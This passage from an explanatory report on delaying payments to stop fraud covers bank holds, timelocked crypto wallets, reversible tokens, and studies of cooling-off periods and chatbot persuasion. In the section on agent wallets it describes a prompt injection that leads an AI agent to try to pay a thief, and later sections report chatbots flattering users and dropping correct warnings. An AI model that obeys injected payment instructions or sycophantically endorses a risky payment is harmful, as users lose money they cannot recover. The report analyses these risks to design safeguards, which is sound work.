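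A bank that holds a payment usually asks the customer what it is for and whether anyone told them to make it. Fraudsters know these questions and coach victims to give false answers, such as that the money is for building work. They may also tell victims that bank staff are involved in fraud, and victims who believe this will lie to the staff who are trying to help them.

Someone acting on a chatbot's advice may pass the same questions without lying. If the bank asks whether anyone has contacted them about an investment, they can truthfully say no, because they started the conversation. A better question would be how they found the recipient, since the answer could lead the bank to check a link the customer took on trust.

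The banks that Frontier Economics interviewed said specialist staff often had to speak to customers directly to interrupt a scam, which they called "breaking the spell". Under the British rules, the bank is expected to explain why it suspects fraud, which makes this easier. A warning that the recipient's account opened last week is harder to dismiss than a general warning about fraud. But the victim can repeat it to the fraudster, who can then prepare a better story.

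Under India's draft rules, customers could name an adult who must approve transfers above a limit the customer chooses. If that person didn't respond within an hour, the bank would cancel the transfer, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026). As with Britain's crypto wait, the payment doesn't go through unless someone acts. The trusted person is also less likely than the customer to have had long contact with the fraudster.

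The April paper would have made the trusted-person check compulsory for people aged 70 and over and for people with disabilities. The November draft makes it voluntary for everyone and excludes transfers through UPI, India's most widely used instant payment system. A customer could therefore avoid the check by using UPI, and a fraudster could tell them to do so. The check would also hold up a legitimate payment if the customer's trusted person was asleep or on a flight.

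Fraudsters can also ask for smaller payments. Under India's original proposal, a victim could have sent ₹50,000 without a wait by splitting it into six payments of less than ₹10,000 each. Singapore's rule on drained accounts prevents this by adding up transfers over 24 hours, though someone could still send a little less than half the balance each day. The power of British banks to hold payments has no minimum amount, and some banks told Frontier Economics that they had moved from simple value thresholds to analysing the type of scam and the customer's risk.

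An exemption for urgent payments creates a similar weakness. The Reserve Bank of India noted that fraudsters might persuade victims to whitelist a payment, which would have let it go through without the one-hour wait. Victims under pressure to act immediately would have needed the wait most, but they would also have been the easiest to persuade to skip it.

A customer whose payment is refused can move to another provider. Firms raised this with the FCA, which confirmed that a bank may use its contact with the customer to discourage them from paying another way. But the bank can't stop them from using an account elsewhere, and the other bank may not know about the refusal.

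The other provider may also be a crypto exchange. Frontier Economics estimates that push payment fraud involving transfers to crypto exchanges rose from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. The increase began before compulsory reimbursement, and crypto use also grew, so tougher banks can't explain all of it. Still, most people interviewed for the evaluation believed fraudsters were changing tactics and some fraud had moved to other payment methods.

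In many crypto frauds, the victim first moves money to an exchange account in their own name. The compulsory reimbursement rules generally exclude payments to a customer's own account, so the bank has less to lose by letting them through. Once the money is there, only the exchange can hold the withdrawal before it reaches the blockchain.

### Shared fraud data and holds at the receiving end

A customer whose bank refuses a payment may try to send it through another provider. If the first bank reported the refusal and the recipient's account, the second could hold the payment immediately. Sharing reports could also mean that banks hold fewer honest payments for each fraudulent one, because a recipient whom another bank has already reported is far more likely to be a fraudster than a typical new payee.

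Britain has made little progress on sharing information about delayed payments. Firms told the FCA that they had no legal framework or shared system for exchanging details of these payments when a customer submits them. The FCA's draft had said that banks should share information, but in response the FCA changed this to encouraging them to do so. Frontier Economics found that efforts to make data sharing compulsory had stalled. A shared system is of little use until most banks join, and small banks may pay more to join than they expect to save.

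India's central bank is working on a Digital Payment Intelligence Platform that would give the sending bank a risk score for the recipient before each payment. This could help when a scammer has coached the victim on what to tell the bank, because the score would not depend on anything the customer said. The platform was still at the prototype stage in April.

The recipient's bank can also hold the money after it arrives. It can see activity that the sender's bank can't, such as a student's account suddenly receiving £30,000 from five strangers. Fraudsters usually move stolen money through "mule" accounts, which belong to people who lend or sell them, so holding the money there can save it even if the victim has ignored every warning.

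British banks have had a strong reason to watch incoming payments since October 2024, when the recipient's bank became responsible for half of each reimbursed loss. Many told Frontier Economics they had improved their monitoring of incoming money, but fewer had added controls on money moving out of a mule account. Sending banks recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims after the policy began.

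The 72-hour power doesn't apply to incoming payments. The Treasury left them out because anti-money-laundering law already requires banks to delay some of them, as Parallel Parliament records. The Financial Conduct Authority lets a bank credit a payment late if releasing the money would break that law, or if the bank's responsible officer can't yet tell whether it would. Its guidance sets no fixed number of days, which helps in a complicated investigation but leaves an honest recipient less sure when they will be paid.

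India's April paper suggested a more mechanical rule for accounts receiving payments. Once an account with no proven need for large payments had received ₹2.5 million in a year, anything more would have arrived as a "shadow credit" that the holder could see but not spend. If the holder couldn't show within 30 days that the payment was genuine, the bank would have returned it. This would have caught large mule accounts but missed a fraudster who spread the money across a hundred small ones. The November draft leaves this rule out too.

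## Delays built into wallets and smart contracts

A smart contract with a timelock can delay a payment from a crypto wallet that a person controls alone, where there is no bank to do so. The delay gives someone time to notice a bad payment and cancel it, but the contract can't identify bad payments itself.

### How a timelocked transfer works

Suppose someone keeps 10,000 USDC in a contract with a 24-hour timelock. The owner can order payments with an everyday key on their phone and cancel pending ones with a second key on a separate device at home. At 10:00 on Monday the owner follows a chatbot's tip and orders a payment of 5,000 USDC to a lending platform.

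1. The contract records the recipient, the amount and a release time of 10:00 on Tuesday. No tokens move.
2. Until then, the cancel key can delete the entry, and the tokens stay where they are.
3. From 10:00 on Tuesday, anyone can tell the contract to make the payment, which then becomes final like any other transfer.

In pseudocode:

```
queue(to, amount):            // everyday key
    id = new_id()
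    pending[id] = (to, amount, now + delay)

cancel(id):                   // cancel key
    delete pending[id]

execute(id):                  // anyone
    require id is in pending
    (to, amount, release_time) = pending[id]
    require now >= release_time
    delete pending[id]
    transfer(to, amount)
```

The last two lines delete the entry before sending the money. In the reverse order, a malicious recipient might be able to trigger the same payment again, which is roughly how the attacker drained the DAO.

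A smart contract can't start itself when the delay ends, so someone has to call `execute`. OpenZeppelin, a company whose contract code many projects reuse, gives this job to an "executor" in its timelock for the Sui blockchain. In a personal wallet, the owner's app or a paid service could do it.

Any command that shortens the delay or replaces a key also has to wait out the delay. Otherwise, a thief with the phone could use the everyday key to set the delay to zero before sending a payment. The pending payment is visible on the blockchain, but the contract doesn't alert anyone, so the owner needs an app that watches for it and sends a notification.

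### Vaults, limits, address lists and cancellable transfers

Developers have proposed wallets like this for over a decade. In *ERC-20R and ERC-721R*, Wang, Wang and Boneh (2022) describe Reversecoin, a blockchain launched in 2015 that gave each account an offline key that could reverse a pending payment or confirm it immediately. They point out that a thief could steal this key or trick the owner into using it. A key that can confirm payments immediately is therefore much more dangerous than one that can only cancel them.

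A vault wallet delays every withdrawal so that the holder of a separate recovery key can cancel it. Ergo's *Reversible Addresses* describes a version for exchanges and mining pools, which keep a key on a server to pay customers automatically. If a hacker steals that key, a trusted party with an offline key can reverse the withdrawals within a set period. A personal vault is safer if the recovery key can also send the whole balance to a backup address chosen in advance. Otherwise, a thief with the everyday key can queue a new withdrawal after each cancellation, and the owner has to cancel each one in time.

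A daily limit lets small payments go through instantly and delays only the amount above the limit. If the limit is $200 and the owner notices a theft after three days, the thief has taken about $600. The contract should count spending over the previous 24 hours, because if the limit resets at midnight, a thief can take $200 at 23:59 and another $200 two minutes later.

With an approved-address list, the owner can pay listed addresses immediately but must wait, say, 24 hours after adding a new address before the contract will pay it. This suits scams like the fake shop and the fake bridge, where the amount looks normal and only the address is wrong. It is awkward for ordinary shopping, because many shops that take crypto generate a new address for each order. Once the wait is over, the address stays approved permanently. A victim who adds a fraudster's address on Monday and sends a $50 test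 payment on Tuesday can send $5,000 on Wednesday without any delay.

Senders can also delay a single transfer. *Reversible ETH Transactions* (Peaster, 2026) describes SLOW, an Ethereum tool that lets the sender choose a delay, such as an hour, a day or a week. The tokens go into a holding contract, which gives the recipient a receipt, and the sender can cancel at any time before the delay ends. After the delay, the recipient has 30 days to claim the tokens. If they don't, the sender can take them back, so tokens sent to an address that nobody controls can also be recovered.

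SLOW was still a beta release in May 2026. The wallet for Chia, another blockchain, has a similar option, and Chia's *Clawback User Guide* demonstrates it with a ten-minute period. Slowlyy, a project on a test network, uses a 30-minute delay for now, and its planned delays are 3 to 30 days.

Tools like SLOW mostly help people who already have doubts, because the sender has to ask for the delay. A thief with the wallet's key will choose an ordinary transfer.

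| Design | What it delays | Most useful against | How a bad payment gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault with a recovery key | Every withdrawal | A stolen everyday key | Nobody notices it in time |
| Daily limit | Amounts above the limit | One large theft or error | As a series of small payments |
| Approved-address list | Payments to new addresses | Fake shops and wrong addresses | The owner has already approved the address |
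| Cancellable transfer | Transfers the sender picks | Typing errors and early doubts | The sender picks an ordinary transfer |

### Reversible tokens

All these designs stop a payment before the recipient can spend it. ERC-20R, the proposal that Wang and Boneh's group made at Stanford University, would let the recipient have the tokens at once but allow a reversal for a short time afterwards, say four days. The token contract would keep two balances for each account, one for tokens that arrived within the last four days and one for older tokens that nobody can take back. A reversal would work as follows:

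1. The victim asks for a freeze, submits evidence and puts down a deposit.
2. A panel of judges, perhaps 12 people drawn at random from a large pool, decides within a day or two. If they agree, the contract freezes the disputed tokens.
3. Both sides present their evidence, which may take weeks or months. The judges then return the tokens to the victim or release them.

The contract cannot freeze a transfer more than four days old. If the judges need two days, the victim has only about two days to notice the theft and file a request.

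By then the thief may have moved the tokens. If a thief takes 100 tokens, sends 25 to each of two accounts and keeps 50, the contract freezes the 50 first and then follows the rest to the other two accounts. Tracing gets harder when stolen and honest money mix. Suppose an account holds 10 tokens of its own, receives 10 stolen ones, pays 10 to Ana and later pays 10 to Ben. Nobody can tell whose tokens are stolen. The proposed rule starts with the most recent payment, so it freezes all 10 of Ben's and none of Ana's.

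Wang and colleagues admit that this may seem unfair to Ben, but they show that dividing the burden evenly can leave part of the stolen sum unfrozen. Their rule always freezes exactly the stolen amount if there are no earlier freezes and nobody has destroyed tokens in the meantime (for instance, by redeeming a stablecoin for dollars).

Tokens that the thief has swapped for ether are a bigger problem, since the ERC-20R contract doesn't control ether. Under the proposal, exchanges would swap tokens for irreversible assets only if the seller had held the tokens for more than four days. This would give the victim time to act before a thief could make the swap. But honest people who had just been paid would also have to wait, or pay a higher fee to an exchange willing to take the risk. Swaps between two reversible tokens could stay instant, because the exchange could ask to reverse its own side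 of the trade. Wang and colleagues therefore call reversibility "viral", because once a few important tokens have it, issuers of other tokens have a reason to add it.

That hasn't happened, and USDC, Tether's token and ether still move under the ordinary rules. According to Forkast, many people in crypto object to the judges as a form of centralisation. Judges might also take bribes, which the proposal tries to prevent by keeping their identities secret until they have voted. Speed is a smaller issue. Melita (2025) gives a time of up to 126 seconds for a related scheme, Recoverable Token, which is far shorter than the two days needed for a decision.

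ERC-20R would do little for people who regret taking a chatbot's advice, because a victim has to offer evidence that the transfer was unauthorised. The theft that emptied a wallet through ChatGPT's code would qualify, but the $5,000 that someone willingly sent to a lending platform would not. Someone whom a fraudster talked into paying would have to argue about what "unauthorised" means, as such victims do with banks.

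Letting senders reverse payments without judges would be worse. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier design that let the sender recall a payment at any time within 30 days. Under that design, a customer could hire someone, receive the finished work and take the money back on day 28.

### What became of Circle's interest in reversible payments

On 25 September 2025 the Financial Times reported that Circle was considering reversible transactions. PYMNTS's *Circle Exploring Refunds in Cases of Fraud or Disputes* quotes the company's president, Heath Tarbert, as saying that Circle was thinking through "the possibility of reversibility". According to Protos' *Circle rarely freezes stolen funds but wants reversible transactions*, the original payment would stand, but Circle might add a layer in which the two parties could agree to make counter-payments, much like credit card refunds.

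Circle has since gone further towards finality. On 16 September 2026 it publicly released its own blockchain, Arc, for financial institutions to use (Lucy, 2026, *Circle publicly releases Arc blockchain to institutions*). Two weeks earlier, in written testimony to a US House committee, Tarbert had described settlement on Arc as "100% final and irreversible". *Dollar Statecraft in the Internet Financial System* (Tarbert, 2026) adds that technical finality is not the same as legal finality, because commercial law and contracts still determine who bears a loss. A court could therefore order a refund of a payment on Arc, but the blockchain wouldn't carry it out.

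Circle does offer escrow. Its *Refund Protocol* (2025), published five months before the interview, is a smart contract that holds a stablecoin payment for a fixed period. Circle credits Alex Kroeger and Kaili Wang, one of the researchers behind ERC-20R, with leading the work. The payer names a refund address at the start. If the boots arrive worn, the seller can send the money back, or an arbiter can order it. The arbiter can send the money only to the seller or to the refund address, and can't hold it beyond the period. A dishonest arbiter therefore can't steal the money directly, but could still buy boots under another name and approve their own refund.

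Sellers can ask for their money early, for a fee. An arbiter might hold back only 5% of a shop's receipts, so a shop that sold $10,000 of goods could withdraw $9,500 immediately. If refunds then exceeded the remaining $500, the arbiter could cover the difference and record it as a debt against the shop's future sales. This makes the system practical for sellers but leaves the arbiter with a loss if the shop disappears before repaying the debt.

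The Refund Protocol is closer to a chargeback than to a cooling-off period, since the payer can't cancel without giving a reason. It also works only if the seller agrees to use it, so a fraudster will ask for an ordinary transfer instead.

Circle has more recently applied the idea to agents. Arc offers developers a sample app in which a client deposits USDC in the smart contract to pay for freelance work, an AI model compares the result with the agreed criteria, and the contract pays the freelancer or refunds the client. In October 2026 Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, outlined a system in which AI jurors and human arbitrators would settle disputes over work done by agents. EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026) notes that he did not present it as available. The same month, PYMNTS's *Getting Money Back Could Be Stablecoins’ Next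 Big Selling Point* (2026) warned that businesses could lack a clear way to recover a stablecoin payment after a fraud or a mistyped address.

### A wallet for an agent

An agent doesn't need the key to everything its owner has. Newer Ethereum standards let a wallet be a program with its own rules about who may authorise what, as Algithami describes, so the agent can have a key with limited powers. One sensible division would be:

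| Action | Agent's key | Person's key |
|---|---|---|
| Pay an approved address, up to $50 a day in total | Immediately | Immediately |
| Make any other payment | After 24 hours | After 24 hours |
| Cancel a pending payment | Its own only | Any |
| Add an address, raise the limit or shorten the delay | Never | After 24 hours |
| Sign a token approval | Never | After 24 hours |

Suppose a prompt injection makes the agent try to send $8,000 to a thief. The contract queues the payment, and the owner gets a phone alert and has a day to cancel. Persuading the agent to raise its limit wouldn't help the thief, because the contract rejects that command from the agent's key. If a fault makes the agent waste its $50 daily allowance at approved shops and the owner notices after a week, the loss is $350.

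A limit in the agent's prompt gives much weaker protection than one in a smart contract. The model reads "Never spend more than $50 a day" as text, along with web pages and invoices, and may misunderstand it, lose track of what it has spent or follow a later instruction that contradicts it. Pash's order to Lobstar Wilde to make no mistakes had the same weakness. A contract compares the payment with the limit and blocks it if it is too large, whatever the agent has read or concluded.

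The person's key has to be somewhere the agent can't reach, because moving the limit out of the prompt isn't enough if the agent can still change it. An agent that controls a laptop can click "approve" in a wallet open in the browser, so it is safer to keep the key on a phone or a separate hardware device.

In ChainClaw, Wei and colleagues keep all private keys away from the reasoning model and have a separate component sign transactions, so the model can't leak a key. But that component will sign any harmful payment that passes the earlier checks, one of which relies on a language model. A limit in the smart contract would still apply if those checks failed.

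The table doesn't specify what happens if the owner does nothing. Under an ordinary timelock, the $8,000 leaves after 24 hours even if the owner was on a flight and never saw the alert. The contract could instead cancel the payment unless the owner approves it after the wait. That seems the better default for payments an agent started, since the owner may not know about them, though it will sometimes make the owner miss a deadline. The contract should also limit how many payments an agent can have pending. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could queue 500 harmless payments and hide the theft among them.

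### Where wallet delays fail or cost too much

Some payments lose their value while they wait. Take a person who has borrowed $8,000 from a lending contract against 5 ether worth $2,400 each. The contract lets outsiders repay part of the loan and take some of the ether at a discount once the loan exceeds 80% of the ether's value, which happens when ether falls below $2,000. At $2,100, the borrower's agent tries to repay $2,000, which would lower the danger point to $1,500. With a 24-hour delay, the repayment may come too late. If an outsider repays $4,000 and takes $4,200 of ether, the delay has cost the borrower $200. (The terms are invented, but many crypto loans work like this.)

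The wallet can avoid this problem by exempting from the delay any repayment of the owner's loan at a named lending service. A thief would gain little from this exemption, because the money goes towards the owner's debt.

Exempting trades from the delay is riskier. An agent with permission to trade freely could swap the whole balance for a worthless token that a fraudster created, and the fraudster would collect the money without receiving a direct transfer. Exempting only trades between a few well-known tokens is safer. A delayed trade will execute at a different price. For a token with a volatility of 60% a year, a typical one-day move is 0.6/√365, or about 3%, which is roughly $157 on a $5,000 trade. The price can move either way, so a long-term investor can probably tolerate the change, but a day trader can't.

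Recipients may also refuse to wait. A shop has no reason to send goods while the buyer can still cancel the transfer, so delaying the payment by a day also delays the delivery by a day. A website that charges an agent one cent for a page through x402 would lose the sale if the payment took a day. This is the main argument for an allowance that lets small payments go through instantly.

Each extra key is another thing the owner can lose. An owner who loses the cancel key can still make payments but can't stop them, and one who loses the everyday key may be unable to move the money. A thief who steals only the cancel key can't take anything, but can block every payment and demand a ransom. The thief can also use the key to cancel any attempt to replace it. A third key, held by a relative for example, solves this if any two of the three keys can replace the other, but it also gives the relative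 some power over the owner's money.

Token approvals are the easiest gap to overlook, because an approved spender can take tokens without a new transfer order. A smart contract wallet can queue approvals as well as payments, as the table above shows. SLOW can't, because it delays only the transfers that people send through it.

Ethereum's *ERC-7721*, a draft standard, would let an owner lock part of a balance in the token contract itself, so that nobody could move that part while it was locked. With 9,500 of 10,000 tokens locked, a fraudulent site with an unlimited approval could take at most 500. But the draft is for ERC-1155 tokens, so it wouldn't protect a balance in USDC, which uses the common ERC-20 standard.

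### Thefts stopped so far

Figures on how many people use delayed wallets, or cancel a bad payment in time, are hard to find. The clearest recent case involves the crypto firm Arcus Labs, where a bookkeeping flaw on 9 November 2026 let one account withdraw more than it held. EconoTimes' *Arcus Uses Reserves to Cover 2.23 Million USDG Shortfall* (2026) reports that about $2.2 million in stablecoins left Arcus. A separate request for about $3 million hit limits on the bridge to another blockchain and was later cancelled. Arcus halted all withdrawals an hour after the incident began.

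The limits gave Arcus time to respond, but Arcus had staff who could investigate and shut down withdrawals at 11 p.m. A person with a timelocked wallet would have to respond alone, with only their phone. The limits also did not stop the $2.2 million from being withdrawn, a loss that would ruin almost any individual.

Freezes by stablecoin issuers have saved much larger sums. According to EconoTimes, Circle said in early November 2026 that it had worked with police to freeze about $1.1 billion in USDC after a breach at the exchange Binance. In 2025, Protos had counted only about $100 million in all of Circle's frozen addresses. But a freeze comes after the theft and depends on the issuer acting quickly. When a hacker took $42 million from the trading platform GMX in 2025, they swapped tens of millions of USDC within an hour for DAI, a stablecoin that nobody can freeze.

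## Whether waiting changes decisions

A timelocked wallet can delay a $5,000 payment for a day, but the payment still goes through if the owner wants to make it the next morning. The effect of the delay depends on what happens to the owner in the meantime. Researchers have rarely tested whether waiting changes decisions about real payments, so most of the evidence comes from studies of bargaining games, small rewards and American gun laws.

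### Three ways a wait could help

A payer may change their mind because they calm down, because they learn something new, or because someone else intervenes. Each requires a different length of wait and different behaviour from the payer.

| What happens during the wait | How long it needs | What the payer should do |
|---|---|---|
| An emotion fades | Minutes to a day | Stay away from whoever or whatever caused it |
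| New information arrives | As long as the check takes | Look up the recipient and the claims in an independent source |
| Someone else steps in | Long enough to reach that person, often a working day or more | Tell them about the payment and answer their questions honestly |

A waiting period can help a panicked payer who does nothing during it, but it helps a payer with a false belief only if they use the time to check. Five minutes is enough to check a shop's web address, and a week doesn't help someone who never checks it. For false beliefs, a clear prompt to check is therefore more useful than extra hours.

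For the third mechanism, the days on which the wait falls matter as much as its length. A 24-hour wait that starts on Saturday evening ends before most bank branches and advice lines reopen on Monday.

### Anger in bargaining games

Economists use the ultimatum game to study whether anger fades. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing, yet many people reject low offers because they feel insulted.

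Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, had 168 students in Maastricht play for €10. In one group, the responders answered as soon as they saw the offer. In the other, they first spent about ten minutes filling in a questionnaire. Without the delay, nobody accepted an offer of €1, and 16% accepted €2. With it, 66% accepted €1 and 75% accepted €2. The questionnaire's topic (favourite colours, puzzles or social justice) made no difference. The effect is very large, but it comes from few people, because each group had 42 responders and only those who received a low offer count towards these percentages.

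A larger experiment with a longer wait found a much smaller effect. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, recruited 1,250 people, mostly German students, to play online. The responders gave an answer, then learned they could change it, and 24 hours later received an email asking for their final decision. Of the responders, 206 had received an unfair offer of two units out of ten.

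Among participants who played for tickets in a lottery with €500 prizes, the rejection rate for the unfair offer fell from 27.7% to 20.5%. Nine of the 11 people who switched to accepting gave a reason like "two lottery tickets are better than none". The rate hardly changed among those who played for cash, going from 42.6% to 39.4%.

Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when people feel that a lot is at stake. The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. In the lottery version, 11 people switched to accepting and three to rejecting, while in the cash version nine switched to accepting and six to rejecting. The stakes in the lottery version weren't very high either, since two tickets gave a 0.4% chance of winning €500.

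The timing of the decision may explain more of the gap between the two experiments. The students in Maastricht waited before they decided anything. Participants in the German experiment had already given an answer before they waited, and 86% of those with an unfair offer kept it. An execution delay also starts after the payer has given the instruction, so it resembles the German experiment, which had the smaller effect. This fits the Australian finding that customers with a cooling-off period mostly kept their purchase unless the seller asked them to reconfirm it.

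Neither game is much like deciding whether to make a bad investment. The players who calmed down accepted money they had wanted to refuse, whereas a payer who reconsiders has to give up something they want. Anger at a stranger's meanness may fade faster than the hope of a large profit. Nobody pressured the players during the wait either, while a fraudster can keep calling the payer.

### Rewards now or later

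Other experiments test impatience, which is closer to what drives a hasty purchase. Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016), in *Waiting to Choose*, paid 122 online workers to count the zeros in large tables, a dull task that took about a minute per table. The workers divided the job between two one-hour periods. Postponing work usually meant counting more tables, so 40 tables in the first hour might become 60 in the second.

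Workers who chose as soon as they saw the options scheduled about 30 tables for the first hour. Those who waited an hour after seeing the options before choosing scheduled about 35, or 17% more. The share of choices that put every table in the first hour rose from 46% to 73%. The effect was smaller and not statistically significant when postponing the work didn't add to it, so the wait seems to have helped people notice the extra work.

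One group waited an hour before seeing the options and chose much like the people who hadn't waited. A laboratory version with 72 people, who couldn't talk to one another or use their phones, found a similar effect of 14%. The people who had waited did no better on three trick questions designed to catch hasty thinking, averaging 2.00 correct answers against 1.97 for those who hadn't. Waiting made people think about the choice already in front of them but didn't make them more careful in general.

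For payments, this means the wait should begin when the payer has the details. The alert should show the recipient, the amount and the reason, because one that shows only that a payment is pending wastes most of the day. The result also counts against the British rule that new crypto customers must wait 24 hours before they see a direct offer, although many of them already know they want to buy bitcoin and so have something to think about.

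Imas and colleagues also tested a waiting period in a grocery shop in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They gave 258 customers a coupon that was worth one bag of flour on the first day and one more bag each day after that, up to five. When customers could use the coupon immediately, 25% took a single bag. When they had to wait until the next day, only 9% did. The wait itself may explain only part of this difference. Customers in the first group could save themselves a second trip by taking one bag immediately, while those in the second group had to come back anyway. Some in the first group may also have doubted that the shop would honour the coupon later.

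In all three studies, people had true information and could work out the better choice with simple arithmetic. Bad advice is harder to correct by thinking it over, because the mistake is in what the person believes. Someone who believes that a lending platform safely pays 20% a year can think about it for a whole day and still reach the same wrong answer.

### Handgun waiting periods

The largest body of evidence on compulsory waits concerns guns. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) used data from 1970 to 2014 to compare American states that introduced or dropped a waiting period, typically two to seven days, with states that didn't. Waiting periods were associated with about 17% fewer gun homicides and no significant change in homicides by other means.

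States that choose a waiting period for handgun purchases may differ from other states in other ways, so "Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths" (2017) also examines a federal law that imposed a five-day wait on 19 states from 1994 to 1998. It again estimates that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by 17%. The law also introduced background checks in many of the same states, and the analysis tried to separate their effect from that of the wait.

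Their result for gun suicides is weaker. The estimated reduction ranged from 7% to 11%, but it didn't hold up when the model allowed each state its own long-term trend. Later studies disagree on the size. *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, a summary by the social science data archive ICPSR, reports that a 2025 study found a fall of about 5%. Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026) estimate 12% in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* Rosanna Smart of the research organisation RAND told Governing that the evidence on waiting periods is moderate.

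Hadah and colleagues also found that each extra day of waiting was associated with fewer gun suicides, which would help determine how long a wait should be. Some of their other results make this hard to rely on. They report a 37% fall among white people but only 12% overall, even though white people account for most gun suicides. And when states repealed their waits, non-gun suicides rose by 12.6% and gun suicides by only 4.5%. Easier access to guns doesn't explain that, so something else was probably changing in those states.

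These studies show that waiting a few days can matter even in decisions about life and death. But waiting works better for guns than for payments, because a buyer who calms down can still collect the gun without anyone dying, while a payer who calms down still loses the money if they forget to cancel.

Luca and colleagues also suggest that the opportunity for violence may pass before the gun arrives, or that the wait may deter people with a temporary motive from buying at all. The second mechanism could apply to payments. A fraudster who needs the money within the hour may give up on a bank that always waits a day, but may switch to another bank or a crypto exchange. Gun laws have the same weakness, though opening another payment app is much easier than driving to another state to buy a gun. According to ICPSR, the laws had the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state border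 where the rules changed.

### How much of a chatbot's influence is left after a day

A silent wait would be enough if a chatbot's influence wore off overnight. Several experiments have retested people after an AI conversation, but the earliest follow-up was a week later.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later.

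Political opinions drift back further. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) followed up British adults one month after they discussed a policy with GPT-4o. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the study in which AI beat champion debaters, followed up 2,782 people after five to ten months.

| What the AI changed | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
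|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | Two months | About all |
| Opinion on a policy | One month | 36–42% |
| Opinion on a policy | Five to ten months | About 14% |
| Donation to charity | About four and a half months | No detectable effect on a new donation |

AI persuaders kept 14% of their influence, which fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. Human persuaders kept a smaller share, falling from 7.3 points to 0.4. This weakens the case for a cooling-off period. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for a collapse in AI's influence once people had time to think, and didn't find one. A collapse was possible because AI's advantage seems to come from packing many claims into long, fast replies.

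The monthly figures allow a rough estimate for one day. If 40% of an effect remains after 30 days and people lose the same fraction every day, then 0.4^(1/30), or 97%, remains after the first. Forgetting usually starts fast and slows down, however, and a constant rate would leave almost nothing after ten months. A curve that drops faster at first is

share left = (1 + t)^−b

With t in hours and b = 0.14, the formula also leaves 40% of the influence after 30 days, but only 64% after one day. Between about two-thirds and nearly all of the influence would therefore survive a one-day wait. This range is a guess based on later measurements of political influence. If it is right, a one-day wait would mainly stop people whom the chatbot had barely persuaded.

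OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that voice conversations with the model still had a 0.8% effect on opinion one week later. It doesn't give the initial effect on the same scale, so the share that remained is unknown.

Willingness to pay might fade faster than opinion. The donations suggest that it doesn't last for months, but the follow-up asked for a new gift, whereas someone with a pending payment has already decided to pay. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between how much an AI conversation changed attitudes and how much it changed behaviour, such as signing a petition, so lasting opinions don't prove that willingness to pay lasts.

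Beliefs about money may be as durable as beliefs about conspiracies. MIT IDE's *AI financial advisors and the surprising ways we put trust in AI* reports that a chatbot built by researchers to correct financial misconceptions produced a significant and lasting shift away from them. That durability helps when the chatbot is right, but if a chatbot wrongly tells someone that the government insures deposits on a crypto platform, they will probably still believe it the next day.

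### Asking the same chatbot again

A payer who asks the same chatbot again during the wait is returning to the source of the advice, which may undo whatever the wait had achieved.

In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants who discussed a real conflict in their lives with a flattering chatbot came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. A personal conflict differs from an investment, but the same effect would be costly when investing, because the chatbot would remove the small doubt that a payer returned with.

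Users can also talk a chatbot out of a correct answer. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested three models by disputing their answers to mathematical and medical questions. In about 15% of cases the model changed to a wrong answer, and in about 44% it changed to a correct one. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may change their answers less readily. Still, the experiment shows why the second conversation can mislead an investor. If the chatbot warns them and they reply that they have done their research, it may drop the warning and agree, and they will take its agreement as independent support.

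The same experiment shows that challenging the chatbot can help when its first answer was wrong. Asking "what would make this a bad idea?" invites the chatbot to look for problems, whereas asking "this is still a good idea, isn't it?" invites it to agree. A payer who has already decided is more likely to ask the second question.

### Second opinions and opposing arguments

A chatbot that argues for the better choice can change what people do with money, at least in an experiment. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of good choices by more than 20 percentage points, while one promoting the worse fund lowered it by almost 30 points. A human adviser with a financial incentive also influenced people's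 choices, but significantly less.

The harmful chatbot remained just as persuasive when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in the outcome. Warning people that an adviser may be biased therefore doesn't replace giving them a second adviser who argues the other way.

In principle, a wallet or bank could supply that second adviser. When the wait starts, a separate model could set out the case against the payment, using facts such as the age of the recipient's website or a regulator's warning. The conspiracy experiment suggests that people will listen even when they hold a view strongly. In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who at first opposed a policy supported it after an AI had argued for it.

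These experiments don't show how someone would react to an opposing chatbot after choosing a real investment and sending the instruction. Study participants have to read the argument, but a payer can close the window. The opposing chatbot might also be wrong. In the political conversations, false claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell them apart. The correlation between the share of false claims and people's feeling that the other side had made things up was only 0.05. Someone who hears one chatbot argue for a platform and another against it may side with whichever chatbot said more.

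If both chatbots are equally unreliable, it's safer to believe the one that says not to pay. Someone who turns down a sound investment can usually buy it next week, perhaps at a higher price, but can't get crypto back after sending it to a fraudster. This doesn't hold for urgent payments, such as repaying a loan before the lender sells the collateral.

People give extra weight to a human second opinion, whether or not it is right. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) describes a field experiment at a large European savings bank, in which some customers received investment advice directly from an AI and others received AI advice on which a banker had the final say. Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved, which HEC Paris attributes to the comfort of having a human in the process. The bankers didn't necessarily make the advice worse, although some people had feared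 they would.

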